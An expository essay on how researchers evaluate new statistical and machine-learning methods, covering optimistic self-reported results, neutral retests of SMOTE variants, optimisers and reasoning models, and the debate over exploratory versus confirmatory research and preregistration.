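The survey covers one narrow field. The person who extracted the results knew which papers were neutral, and the count does not reflect how large each win was. Buchka and colleagues also could not calculate confidence intervals, because many of the comparisons depended on one another. Some gap would appear even if all reporting were honest, because disappointing methods often go unpublished and some published methods were lucky in their first comparison.

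A larger record exists for SMOTE, a 2002 technique for data in which one class is rare. It creates artificial examples of the rare class by placing new points between existing ones, and researchers have proposed many variants and rivals. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) examined 69 studies that each proposed a method for such data. In 68 of them, the researchers ranked their own method best overall, although in 41 cases they named an exception. Whenever researchers in a later study from the collection tested one of these top-ranked methods, they ranked it below their own. These later researchers were also judging their own methods, so their rankings are no more trustworthy than the original ones.

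Kovács, who had no stake in the ranking, tested 85 of these techniques on 104 datasets in 2019. Intharah and colleagues report the results as AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random case from the rare class higher than a random case from the common class. The best technique beat plain SMOTE by only 0.003 to 0.009, depending on the learning algorithm. SMOTE itself made a larger difference, raising the average AUC of a decision tree from 0.812 to 0.881. But when Intharah and colleagues used stronger algorithms, random forests and gradient boosting, they found no significant difference in AUC between using SMOTE and leaving the data unchanged. SMOTE therefore seems to help weak learners but not strong ones.

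Only one of the 69 studies reported no advantage for its own method over simple alternatives. That study was also the only one with a protocol registered in advance, but one case isn't enough to show that the protocol led to the different result.

### Exchanging study designs

Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, took two methods, proposed by different teams, for each of two tasks. They reproduced each team's results, then tested each method with the datasets, competing methods and performance measures that the other team had chosen. The first task was dividing cancer patients into subtypes using molecular data. A good division should separate patients who survive for different lengths of time, and one team also checked whether the subtypes differed in clinical features such as tumour stage. The second task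 was finding genes that are more active in one group of samples than in another, using simulated data.

| Method | Task | In its inventors' design | In the other team's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| PINSPlus | Cancer subtypes | Clearly first of 4; significant survival differences in 25 of 34 datasets | No better than fourth of 8 on any of four measures |
| NEMO | Cancer subtypes | First or joint first on two of four measures | Still first; significant differences in 16 of 34 datasets |
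| SFMEB | Gene activity | First in 13 of 15 settings | Last in 17 of 24 settings, clearly first in 5 |
| MBCdeg | Gene activity | Good when few genes differed, but failed in some other settings | Last in 10 of 15 settings, second in 4 |

Three of the four methods did worse. When the researchers swapped one part of the design at a time, the datasets made the largest difference in both tasks. This is surprising for the cancer data, because both teams had used The Cancer Genome Atlas and the same three kinds of molecular measurement. PINSPlus's design covered 34 cancers, including all ten in NEMO's, and PINSPlus found significant survival differences for nine of those ten in its inventors' version of the data. Nießl and colleagues attribute the change in results mainly to how the teams had prepared the data. For breast cancer, for example, NEMO's inventors kept the 5,000 methylation variables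 that varied most between patients, while PINSPlus's inventors kept more than 360,000.

Nießl and colleagues offer two explanations that do not assume the inventors picked designs to favour their own methods. The first is that Nießl and colleagues were not experts in any of the four methods, so they kept the settings from the original papers, whereas PINSPlus's inventors might have rescaled the new data before using it. Nießl and colleagues chose all settings before seeing results so that they could not favour one side, but those settings could still have been poor.

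The other explanation is that a method may have been tested outside the field it was meant for, or on data where its strengths don't matter. SFMEB works without normalisation, a step that can distort the results of competing methods when the two groups of samples are very different. Its inventors simulated such data and the other team didn't. MBCdeg was tested on simulations with only one sample per group. Two standard methods for the task are explicitly not intended for such data, and MBCdeg's inventors had never said that theirs was.

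SFMEB's inventors had miscalculated some AUC values, but the error raised only the scores of competing methods. With the correct values, SFMEB led by more than they had reported, which is evidence against deliberate bias.

The experiment therefore shows that good results often depend on the study design, but it doesn't show why. Nießl and colleagues suggest involving a method's inventors in later studies. If the inventors had adjusted their methods to the new data without seeing the results, any remaining drop in performance could not be due to the retesters' inexperience. Whether inexperience caused the drop matters for judging the inventors, but it matters less to somebody choosing a method, who is usually not an expert either and may well see the same drop.

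Four methods are also too few to generalise from, and they were not typical, because Nießl and colleagues needed papers with public code that ran without errors. Such papers were so hard to find that the team stopped at two per task. Rebuilding a method from its description is also difficult. According to *RECLAIM* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce machine-learning papers, Raff reproduced 162 of 255 papers without using the authors' code. The best agent in *RECLAIM* reproduced 15% of the papers it had to reimplement. When a reproduction fails, nobody can retest the claim, though it may still be true.

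### Retests in machine learning

Machine learning has a long history of disappointing retests. Herrmann and colleagues, in *Position*, quote Melis and colleagues (2018), who retested the LSTM, a text-processing design from the 1990s. When properly regularised (restrained from fitting noise), it outperformed more recent language models. Christodoulou and colleagues (2019) reviewed studies that predicted patients' outcomes and found no benefit of machine learning over logistic regression. Herrmann and colleagues list a study of recommender systems by Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues (2021) among those with similar findings.

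Retests from 2025 and 2026 have more often shrunk a claimed gain than erased it. One example concerns optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. AdamW has long been the standard optimiser for language models, but inventors of newer ones have claimed to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) carefully tuned AdamW and ten alternatives on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. They found that changing one setting in a widely used AdamW recipe could double its speed on a small model, so many of the twofold gains were due to a weak baseline. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the lead shrank to about 1.1 times for the largest models.

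People who retest a method can also tune it badly. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, suspected that this had happened to the new optimisers on large models, where a full search for good settings takes too much computation. They worked out rules for changing the settings as a model grows. Three of the new optimisers then stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 0.19 to 1.4 billion weights, but quickly lost this advantage when the wrong rules were used.

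Small tuning errors matter so much because a language model's loss (its prediction error) falls very slowly as computing power increases. If the loss *L* is proportional to *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is the amount of computation, then for small changes

Δ*C*/*C* ≈ −(1/0.05) · Δ*L*/*L*.

A loss that is 2% too high therefore looks like a waste of about 40% of the computation.

The two studies do not necessarily contradict each other, since Wen and colleagues got their figure of 1.1 from models trained on eight times the usual amount of data for their size. Both found that the best new optimisers beat AdamW, but neither supports a general twofold gain. A third team ranked the new optimisers differently, and Wen and colleagues attribute the difference largely to that team processing much less text per training step. A retest has its own design choices, so its result isn't automatically the right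 one.

For mathematical reasoning, chance was a larger problem. In 2025 many groups used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to improve small language models. They often reported results on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems on which a single extra correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found that one model's score could have a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points between runs that differed only in the random seed. They retested the published models with ten runs each, and also used the following year's problems:

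| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B (starting point) | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| – after training as Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| – after training as DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B (starting point) | 20.7% | 8.7% |
| – after training as LIMR | 30.7% | 7.8% |
| – after training as Oat-Zero | 28.0% | 8.8% |

The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10–15% on several tests, but the retest found no significant improvement. DeepScaleR gained about eight points on both the 2024 and the 2025 problems. LIMR and Oat-Zero improved a good deal on the 2024 problems but hardly at all on the 2025 ones, which Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret as overfitting. Both models did improve on other collections of problems, so their training had some benefit. Models trained on worked solutions kept their gains more consistently.

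These results count against particular reinforcement-learning recipes, not the approach in general. By October 2026, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) had described the gains from reinforcement learning in mathematics as substantial. The remaining dispute was whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new abilities or brings out those it already has.

Methods that need a lot of computation sometimes score only slightly higher than methods that need little. *Big Claims, Small Margins* (Podstawski, 2026) examined methods that use language models to classify linked documents, such as scientific papers that cite each other. On 24 tasks from three studies, it compared the best published result with several baselines that need little computation. One baseline, which counts words and then corrects its predictions using linked documents, scored a median of 2.3 points below the best published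 result. On 15 tasks it came within 3 points or did better. But the published method was significantly better on 12 of the 22 tasks where a test was possible, and significantly worse on only one.

The published figure was the highest score among several methods on the test data, so luck probably raised it a little. That can't explain the gap on the Reddit data, where the low-compute baseline was more than 10 points behind. Podstawski also found that the code for one published method chose its settings by their test scores. Repeating this procedure with three simpler models raised their accuracy by 0.3 points on average and by 0.9 at most, which is too little to create a large lead.

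*Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) used language models to build simple competitors to deep-learning methods published in major journals across many sciences. The simple method did at least as well on 12 of 36 tasks, which is a lot for published advances, though the deep-learning method did better on the other 24.

Weak baselines are common enough that retesters should expect to find them. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used a language model to extract 27,723 results from 885 papers on learning from networks. In 67.1% of the papers analysed, at least one method had a significantly lower score than another paper had already recorded for it on the same dataset. This figure somewhat overstates the problem, because a paper with many results has many chances to include a low one, the best of several earlier scores is partly luck, and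 some of the papers may have used different test procedures. On the dataset with the highest rate, 29.6% of individual results were significantly below an earlier score for the same method. Fewer papers had such low results on the datasets of the Open Graph Benchmark, which has a public leaderboard of the best known scores.

None of these figures gives the share of all published claims that would hold up if retested. Researchers tend to retest claims they doubt or that matter a great deal, and they can most easily retest methods whose inventors shared their code.

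### When the scores fall but the ranking survives

The best-known evidence on the other side is *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), in which Recht and colleagues tested existing models on new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy fell on both, by 11–14% on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed. Each point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images, not to years of reusing the old test sets.

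A simple model shows when a ranking will survive such a drop. Let *S*ᵢ be the old score of method *i* and *N*ᵢ its new one, with

*N*ᵢ = *a* + *b* · *S*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ.

Here *a* and *b* are the same for every method, and *e*ᵢ is whatever affects method *i* alone, such as luck or a poor choice of settings. The difference between methods A and B on the new test is then

*N*_A − *N*_B = *b*(*S*_A − *S*_B) + (*e*_A − *e*_B).

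The constant *a* cancels out, so harder images can lower every score by ten points without changing the order. If *b* is greater than 1, the gaps widen. The order changes only if the last term outweighs the original gap.

For example, let *a* = −19 and *b* = 1.1, and suppose two models scored 76% and 70% on the old test. Without individual effects, they would score 64.6% and 58.0% on the new one. If the individual effects are independent and have a standard deviation of one point, the claim that the first model is better will almost certainly hold up on the new test. But if the original scores were 76.0% and 75.5%, the order would reverse about 35% of the time.

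The comparisons behind the individual effects also need to be fair. Inventors often tune rival methods less carefully than their own, so a retest that tunes every method equally shrinks the new method's lead. On ImageNet, research groups generally report scores for models they have tuned themselves, so most models were tuned by people who wanted them to do well. This is probably one reason why rankings held up on ImageNet but less often in the survey by Buchka and colleagues.

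In Kaggle competitions, each team tunes its entry and sees its scores on one part of the test data, while the final ranking depends on a hidden part. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) found little overfitting in these competitions. However, the hidden part contains only new cases of the same kind, so this finding doesn't show how well the entries would do on other kinds of data.

Corrections that affect only some methods are more likely to change a ranking than corrections that affect all of them. *Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning* (2026), on prediction from linked database tables, reports that the AUC of affected methods fell by two to six points when researchers re-evaluated them on a corrected version of a task. If the other methods' scores stay the same, a drop of that size can easily change the order of methods with similar scores.

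General findings about what improves prediction can also hold up after the ranking of methods changes. One example is the survival benchmark's finding that predictions improve when the few clinical variables are protected from being swamped by molecular data. Wissel, Rowson and Boeva (2023), in *Systematic comparison of multi-omics survival models*, tested this again with 12 methods, eight of them based on deep learning, on 17 cancer datasets. When they combined clinical data with gene activity, no method ordered patients by risk significantly better than the best model using clinical data alone, and only block forest had a significantly better Brier score.

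Methods that kept the different kinds of data separate again did better than those that pooled them. Adding more kinds of molecular data usually made predictions worse. When Wissel and colleagues gave block forest all seven kinds of data instead of two, its score on a version of the C-index fell from 0.637 to 0.619.

The later team chose its own competing methods and procedures, so its agreement with the earlier benchmark is good evidence that the earlier benchmark's main conclusions did not depend on one team's choices. But both teams used data from The Cancer Genome Atlas, so neither study can show whether the conclusions hold for patients elsewhere.

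## Why do real studies fall between exploration and confirmation?

The survival benchmark had a definite question, and its researchers settled much of the design before running the experiments. They still had to make some decisions along the way, so the study was neither purely exploratory nor strictly confirmatory. Lange and colleagues, some of whom worked on the benchmark, therefore suggest treating research on methods as a continuum, with pure exploration and strict confirmation as idealised ends.

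*Means to valuable exploration* (Höfler, Scherbaum and colleagues, 2022) repeats the definitions that Wagenmakers and colleagues gave psychologists in 2012 for the two ends of the continuum between exploration and confirmation. At the exploratory end, researchers find the hypothesis in the data, while at the confirmatory end, they write out the entire analysis plan before they test the first participant, so they cannot adapt the analysis to surprises. Höfler and colleagues remark that a continuum matches researchers' experience of running into unexpected difficulties with their data.

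### What moves a study along the continuum

A precise hypothesis moves a study towards confirmation because more possible results would contradict it than would contradict a vague one. If a researcher predicts that her method will halve the error rate on datasets with fewer than 500 cases, a reduction of 10% contradicts her prediction but fits the vaguer claim that her method is better.

A study also becomes more confirmatory as its researchers fix more of their choices in advance. How much more depends on which choices they fix, because some affect the result more than others. In the 288 reanalyses of the survival benchmark, for example, changing the performance measure usually affected the ranking much more than changing the rule for failed runs. A team that fixes the rule but leaves the measure open therefore keeps most of its freedom to influence the ranking.

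Data can also be more or less independent of the idea being tested. A researcher can test an idea on the datasets that suggested it, on new cases from the same sources, on datasets she has only read about, or on datasets that nobody in her field has seen. Researchers also vary in how neutral they are, from inventors who test their own method to teams that run neutral comparison studies.

These four features can vary separately, so studies are hard to place on a single scale from exploratory to confirmatory. Suppose we score two studies from 0 to 1 on each feature. In one, an inventor registers a precise prediction about her own method and tests it on mostly new data. In the other, a neutral team carefully plans a comparison but makes no prediction.

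| | Inventor's registered test | Neutral comparison without a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of the hypothesis | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Choices fixed in advance | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Independence of the data | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Neutrality | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Average, all features equal | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Average, neutrality counted twice | 0.60 | 0.68 |

The inventor's study is more confirmatory than the other if all features count equally, but less confirmatory if neutrality counts twice. The definition of confirmatory research doesn't specify which weights to use. The order is the same under any weights only when one study is ahead on every feature.

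An average can also hide a fatal flaw. A neutral team might fix a precise hypothesis and a complete plan, then run the test on the datasets that suggested the hypothesis. The study would score 1, 1, 0 and 1, for an average of 0.75, but it would test almost nothing because the hypothesis already fitted those data. Safeguards can partly make up for a lack of neutrality, but not for this reuse of data.

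A single line from exploration to confirmation is a useful reminder that intermediate cases exist, and it works for comparing two studies when one is further along on every feature. For most other purposes, reporting the features separately is more informative. Even then, the report may leave out how the data came about. Feest and Devezer (2025) warn that people who restrict exploration to data analysis risk neglecting this, and may take the data as given when they should be debating their quality and relevance. In a benchmark, this would include asking who collected the datasets and why they ended up in a public repository.

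Höfler and colleagues accept the continuum as a description but want a strict boundary between exploration and confirmation when researchers report their results. They count a claim as confirmed only if it passes a test that it would probably have failed if it were false, and if outsiders can check that the data did not influence the standard for passing. They see preregistration as the best available check, so they would treat every analysis without it as exploratory. They admit that this will misclassify some analyses that were done properly, but consider it necessary in psychology because exaggerated evidence has done so much damage there.

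The two views are compatible. A reader deciding whether to rely on a result needs a cutoff, and the cutoff is less arbitrary if she also knows how far the study was from meeting it.

### A prediction about tossed coins

Lange and colleagues illustrated the strict end with a study from outside their field. In *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023) tested a prediction from physics. Diaconis, Holmes and Montgomery had argued in 2007 that a tossed coin usually wobbles, meaning the axis it spins around changes direction during flight. In their model, the wobble makes the coin spend more time with its starting side up, so it lands on that side more often. A bias towards the opposite side would contradict the model. The amount of wobble in people's tosses can't be derived from the theory alone, so Diaconis and colleagues measured real tosses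 and estimated the probability of landing on the starting side at about 51%.

An effect this small is hard to detect. Two earlier volunteers each tossed coins 20,000 times. Their coins landed on the starting side 51.2% and 50.1% of the time, so the results did not settle whether the effect exists.

Before collecting their data, Bartoš and colleagues registered two hypotheses about the probability that a tossed coin lands on the side it started on. Under the first, it is exactly 50%. Under the second, which follows a physical model of coin tossing, it is higher than 50%, most likely close to 51% and very probably below 52%. They also registered the test, a Bayes factor. Then 48 people tossed 44 kinds of coin a total of 350,757 times, and the coins landed on their starting side 178,079 times, or 50.8%. The Bayes factor was about 1.8 × 10¹⁷, meaning the data were that many times more probable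 under the second hypothesis than under the first.

However, the registered test assumed that every toss had the same chance of landing on its starting side, no matter who tossed the coin. In fact people differed, with an estimated standard deviation of 1.56 percentage points. If all tosses were alike, the standard error of the overall share would be

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 350,757) ≈ 0.0008, or 0.08 percentage points.

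But if the question is how people in general toss coins, the sample is closer to 48 people than to 350,757 tosses. The differences between people alone then give a standard error of roughly

1.56 / √48 ≈ 0.23 percentage points,

which is almost three times as large. Bartoš and colleagues therefore added a model that allows for differences between people and between coins, and labelled it exploratory. It reduced the factor from 1.8 × 10¹⁷ to 2,359. This is still strong evidence, and it is the figure they put in their abstract.

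In this case the exploratory analysis was more conservative, and reporting only the registered test would have greatly overstated the evidence. Researchers can easily make the same mistake in a benchmark by planning a test that treats thousands of test cases as independent when they come from a handful of datasets.

Several other findings in the paper were also exploratory. At a reviewer's suggestion, the researchers looked at how the bias changed with practice. They estimated that it started at about 51.5% and shrank as people tossed more coins, perhaps because people learned to toss with less wobble. The researchers could not rule out tiredness or fading attention as the cause.

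The study was also not fully neutral. All but one of the tossers were co-authors, and they knew the hypothesis. The researchers audited recordings of 90 sequences of 100 tosses and found a similar bias, so errors in writing down the results are unlikely to explain it. They thought it unlikely that some people had influenced how their coins fell, but could not rule it out. So even this study, which Lange and colleagues picked as a model of strict confirmation, is strict mainly in its central test.

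### Exploring with a conjecture in mind

The other two examples that Lange and colleagues discuss come from their own group. Herrmann, Kazempour and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing cluster analysis via topological manifold learning*, studied how one existing method can help another to find clusters. (Moritz Herrmann is also the first author of the survival benchmark and of *Position*.)

DBSCAN finds the clusters. It counts the points within a fixed radius of each point and joins crowded neighbourhoods together. Users don't have to specify the number of clusters, but they have to choose the radius, and a radius that suits a dense cluster may break a sparse one into pieces.

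The other method, UMAP, redraws the data before DBSCAN sees them. It first links every point to its nearest neighbours. The link from point *i* to a neighbour at distance *d* has the weight

exp(−(*d* − *ρ*ᵢ) / *σ*ᵢ),

where *ρ*ᵢ is the distance from *i* to its closest neighbour and *σ*ᵢ adjusts to how crowded the surroundings are. UMAP then arranges the points in a new space, usually with far fewer dimensions, so that strongly linked points lie close together and the others move apart. Because each distance counts relative to its surroundings, dense and sparse clusters should look more alike in the new space, and a single radius is more likely to work for both.

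Herrmann, Kazempour and colleagues had reasons to expect UMAP to improve clustering. Its developers had conjectured that it might help methods like DBSCAN, but said this needed further investigation. Other researchers had argued on theoretical grounds that clusters are the connected pieces of a dataset's shape, a kind of structure UMAP is designed to preserve. Lange and colleagues call such hypotheses "unspecific". They gave the team an idea to test, but didn't specify how large the benefit should be, on which data it should appear, or what result would count against it.

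The team designed simulated datasets with well-known difficulties, such as irrelevant variables and clusters of different density, and then used real ones. DBSCAN found clusters better after UMAP had transformed the data, and the improvement was very large on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. DBSCAN also became much less sensitive to its settings. The simulated datasets helped to explain why by showing which features of the data UMAP keeps and which it distorts.

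The researchers mainly claimed that redrawing the data first *can* improve clustering and *can* outperform more complex methods. They did not claim that UMAP and DBSCAN were the best pair of methods. One clear example is enough to establish that something can happen, so testing more datasets makes the result more interesting but could hardly refute it.

A confirmatory follow-up would need a claim that could fail. For example, the team could predict that, on at least 15 of 20 new datasets, UMAP will at least double the range of radii that bring DBSCAN within 5% of its best score. They would still have to decide what counts as a good score. Lange and colleagues point out that confirmation is especially difficult for methods that work without known answers, because there is no direct measure of success. A researcher can check whether DBSCAN recovers the ten digits in MNIST, but someone else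 might reasonably want to group the images by handwriting style.

### What the survival benchmark planned and what it improvised

The survival benchmark is closer to the confirmatory end. Herrmann and colleagues wanted to know whether molecular data improve the predictions doctors could make from clinical data alone, a question on which earlier studies disagreed. According to Lange and colleagues, Herrmann's team chose the datasets, variables, methods and software before running the experiments.

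They selected the datasets by rules that did not depend on how any method performed. They started with 26 cancers for which the public database had more than 100 patients and the required kinds of data. They dropped three datasets that turned out to lack one of these kinds. They also dropped five in which fewer than 5% of the patients had died, because a method can learn little about survival from so few deaths. This left 18 datasets.

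The researchers also disclosed that some of them had helped develop three of the methods, including block forest, which performed best on average. For the other methods, they asked the software's maintainers to check the setup. The benchmark was therefore only partly neutral, but readers could take this into account, and the researchers did not declare block forest the winner.

The researchers report their improvised decisions under the heading "Failures and refinement of the study design". When some fits failed, they scored them with a rule from earlier benchmarks. One random-forest program would not work with their system for running parallel jobs under Linux, so they ran it under Windows. This makes its running times hard to compare with those of the other methods.

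The largest change was to drop the sparse group lasso (SGL) from the main comparison. SGL is a regression method that can discard whole groups of variables, and a single fit took several days on the large datasets. The researchers had planned 25 fits on each of the seven largest, which would have taken almost a year of computing time even at two days per fit. Changing some of SGL's settings barely helped, and its developers did not reply to the researchers. The researchers still reported SGL's results for four small datasets. Its average Brier score on these was 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 of a random prediction, so there is no sign that they had removed a strong competitor.

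None of these decisions looks like an attempt to favour a method. A reader can judge this only because the paper describes them.

### Rough confirmatory research

Lange and colleagues classify the survival benchmark as rough confirmatory research, a middle category that John Tukey described in 1973. They quote the psychologists Fife and Rodgers (2022), who define it as evaluating specific hypotheses that "may not be ready for the rigor" of a strict test. Rough confirmatory research follows the same principles as strict confirmation but leaves the researcher some room to adapt.

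The benchmark fits this description in most respects. The researchers designed the study around a specific question and used significance tests, but treated the results as provisional. They had not planned every decision, and they could not say exactly which other datasets their conclusions applied to.

That last problem affects machine learning in general. In *Position*, Herrmann and colleagues argue that confirmatory research in the field can only be rough at present. The usual significance tests were developed for random samples from a population of interest. A medical researcher can at least try to describe the patients her trial represents, but a collection of public datasets is not a random sample from any defined population. Researchers disagree about whether machine learning is mature enough for stricter tests. Herrmann and colleagues do not regard roughness as a defect, because it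 gives researchers flexibility they would lose in a strict test.

The benchmark fits less well in that the researchers asked a specific question, whether molecular data would help, but as far as the paper shows, did not predict an answer, such as an improvement of at least 0.02 on the C-index or no improvement. A strict reader could call the study well-planned exploration, and Höfler and colleagues would count it as exploratory unless its analyses had been preregistered.

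The category could also become an excuse, since anyone whose planned test went wrong could afterwards call it rough confirmation. The benchmark differs from a pseudo-confirmatory study because it reports which parts were improvised and words its conclusions accordingly. The later study that reached similar conclusions about clinical and molecular data makes the benchmark more credible, but whether the benchmark deserved the label did not depend on that study.

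### What blurs the line in practice

Methods often crash or fail to converge in large benchmarks, and planning can deal with most of these failures. Lange and colleagues ask for backup plans in the study protocol, and Höfler and colleagues show what one can look like: use model A if the estimation converges, and model B otherwise. A trial run helps show which backup plans are needed. For example, one fit on a large dataset would have revealed the problem with SGL. If the team looks only at failures and running times, not scores, it learns nothing that could tempt it to favour a method.

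No plan covers every failure. When something unforeseen happens, researchers can still choose a solution before they see how it affects the ranking, and report when and why they chose it. Höfler and colleagues consider a departure from the plan harmless if it is made, for example, to replace a model whose assumptions turned out to be wrong, and not to obtain a smaller p-value. Outsiders can rarely verify the purpose, but if the researchers report the results under both the old and the new rule, readers can see whether the change affected them.

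Pawel and colleagues describe the line between exploratory and confirmatory research as blurry when researchers rerun simulations in rounds, because each round uses newly simulated data but builds on the results of the last. The first round may be exploratory and a later one confirmatory. Yet they suggest that a single simulation, carefully designed and justified by outside knowledge, often provides more relevant evidence than a series that researchers have kept adjusting.

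Planning can't remove the early rounds, and it shouldn't, because researchers use them to learn what to test. It can make the last round a proper test if researchers first fix the hypothesis and choose the conditions for reasons other than the earlier results. They also need new random numbers because, as Pawel and colleagues point out, a larger rerun with the same seed may contain the old data. Suppose method A leads by one point purely by luck in a first round with 200 datasets. If researchers rerun the program with 1,000 datasets and the same seed, the first 200 may be identical to the old ones, which would give A an expected lead of 0.2 points. A new seed removes this lead. For the earlier rounds, researchers can only report how many they ran and what they changed.

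When a study uses well-known public datasets, the researchers may already know how similar methods perform on them, and planning can reduce this problem but not remove it. For example, the UMAP study used three datasets, including MNIST, on which an earlier team had already found an improvement from combining UMAP with a close relative of DBSCAN. Even a precise prediction for those datasets would not have been a real test, because similar results were already known. New datasets would solve the problem, where they exist.

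In the survival benchmark, prior knowledge may have entered less obviously, through the choice of clinical variables. Most had missing values, so the researchers had to decide which to keep. They kept standard ones such as age and tumour stage, and added variables that earlier studies of each cancer had found useful. This was sensible, and they chose without looking at their own results. But if some of those earlier studies had used patients from the same public database, the selection already reflected who had survived. That would have made the clinical data look slightly more useful than they are for new patients, which matters because the study's purpose was to compare clinical and molecular data. Nobody has shown that this happened. Lange and colleagues want protocols to list what the team knows about each dataset and what others have found with it, so that readers can consider the possibility.

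A paper can contain both exploratory and confirmatory analyses as long as it labels them. A protocol helps by listing the confirmatory analyses separately, as Lange and colleagues recommend, but the published paper also has to keep the labels. In the earlier version of the coin paper, the abstract called the study preregistered and the findings about practice exploratory. Both words are missing from the abstract of the journal version, *Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Same Side They Started* (2025). The findings are the same, and the new abstract still presents the bias as a prediction from an existing model, but someone who reads only that abstract can't tell that the researchers registered their test before collecting the data.

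Unwritten expectations are the easiest of these causes to remove. Before running a study, a researcher can spend half an hour writing down what she expects and filing it with a date. She will probably have to make her expectations more precise. If she wrote "UMAP should help", for example, she would need to add how much, on which data and by what measure. If she can't, her study is exploratory. Once she has seen the results, it is too late to plan, but she can still report that she expected them and kept no record, which helps readers judge how far to trust the words "as expected".

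## Is the distinction itself sound?

Recording a dated prediction is worthwhile only if it matters when the prediction was made. Some psychologists, statisticians and philosophers doubt that it does. Most of them were writing about psychology, where reformers had made the distinction between exploratory and confirmatory research central to their answer to failed replications. Their objections don't all apply equally well to research on methods.

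### What the distinction rests on

*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* (Devezer, Navarro and colleagues, 2021) quotes two well-known defences of the distinction before attacking them. Wagenmakers and colleagues (2012) wrote that under a "statistical law", researchers may use their data only once when testing a hypothesis. Nosek and colleagues (2018) wrote that the standard tools of statistical inference assume prediction, meaning that a p-value is informative only if the researcher settled on the analysis before seeing the data.

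Rubin and Donkin (2022), in *Exploratory hypothesis tests can be more compelling than confirmatory hypothesis tests*, who are also critics, spell out the reasoning behind such statements. It goes roughly like this:

1. A result cannot add support to a hypothesis if the researcher used that same result to justify the hypothesis.
2. A researcher who states her hypothesis before the results exist cannot have used them.
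3. A researcher who states it afterwards may have used them, and readers often can't tell.
4. Other things being equal, readers should therefore trust the later hypothesis less.

This is a modest conclusion about what readers can know. It is consistent with many unplanned tests being perfectly good, as Rubin and Donkin acknowledge. The "statistical law" is a much stronger claim and is easier to refute.

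### Using the same data twice

Devezer and colleagues use the t-test to refute the claim that using the same data more than once invalidates a test. To test whether an average difference is zero, a researcher divides the observed average by its standard error. If she knew the true spread of the data, she could compare this ratio with a normal distribution. She usually has to estimate the spread from the same data that gave her the average, so the ratio follows the wider t distribution. The test is valid because it uses that distribution. She can use her data as often as she likes if her calculation accounts for each use.

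The same principle applies to a hypothesis that comes from the data. Suppose a researcher looks at which of two methods has the higher average score, then runs a one-sided 5% test of whether that method is really better, using the usual cutoff of 1.645 standard errors. Because she always tests in the direction the data favour, her false-alarm rate is 10%. Raising the cutoff to 1.96 returns it to 5%.

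Devezer and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with a million repetitions. They drew two samples from populations with no real difference, checked which sample had the larger median, and tested for a difference in that direction. The test had the right error rate when they corrected for choosing the direction this way, but without the correction, false alarms could be twice as common as they should have been. They also simulated a researcher who sticks to a registered test that assumes normally distributed data when the data are not normal. That test had too many false alarms at some significance levels, so planning a test in advance does not make it valid. The coin-tossing study is a real example, since its registered test treated all the tossers as alike and greatly overstated the evidence.

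The trouble with this solution is that the researcher has to know how she chose the test. Suppose she follows up a lead only if it is larger than one standard error, and she observes a lead of two. The ordinary one-sided p-value is 0.023. But chance alone would produce a lead worth following up only 15.9% of the time, so the corrected p-value is

0.023 / 0.159 ≈ 0.14.

If a researcher can't say how large a lead would have caught her attention, she has nothing to divide by. Researchers on forking paths usually can't say, because they never made a rule. Devezer and colleagues accept that caution about reusing data is sometimes justified, and that turning the theory into tools ordinary researchers can use takes intensive work. So the law is wrong, but "test it on new data" is still good advice for anyone who can't write down how she arrived at her hypothesis.

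People who study methods can sometimes write down exactly how a result was selected, because a program selected it. Suppose a program compares A and B on 60 datasets in 12 different ways and reports the largest lead for A. The researcher can randomly decide, for each dataset, whether to swap the labels A and B, then rerun the entire search and record the largest lead. If she does this 10,000 times and only 200 runs produce a lead at least as large as the real one, the corrected p-value is about 0.02. This accounts for all 12 comparisons and the correlations between them. The test is of whether the two methods are interchangeable, which is a narrower question than whether their averages are equal. It also can't correct for anything she tried by hand before she wrote the program.

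### Does it matter which came first?

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a theory gains more support from predicting a result than from accommodating it (being made to fit a result already known). Rubin and Donkin trace one side of the debate to John Stuart Mill in 1843 and John Maynard Keynes in 1921. Keynes thought that if a prediction was a mere guess, the luck of having made it before the evidence arrived "adds nothing whatever to its value".

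Rubin and Donkin agree with him. They think readers should check whether the result appears among the reasons for the hypothesis. Readers can do this from the argument alone, without knowing when anyone thought of the hypothesis. Suppose a researcher notices that method A beats method B on datasets with many missing values. She suspects that A handles missing values better and deduces that its lead should grow if she deletes values from the complete datasets in her collection. The idea came from her results, but the deletion experiment is a real test because A's lead might not have grown.

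Now suppose she finds a ten-year-old theorem which implies that A should win when values are missing. She looked for the theorem because of her result, but its proof does not use that result. Rubin and Donkin would say that the original result supports the hypothesis in this case too, even though she knew it beforehand.

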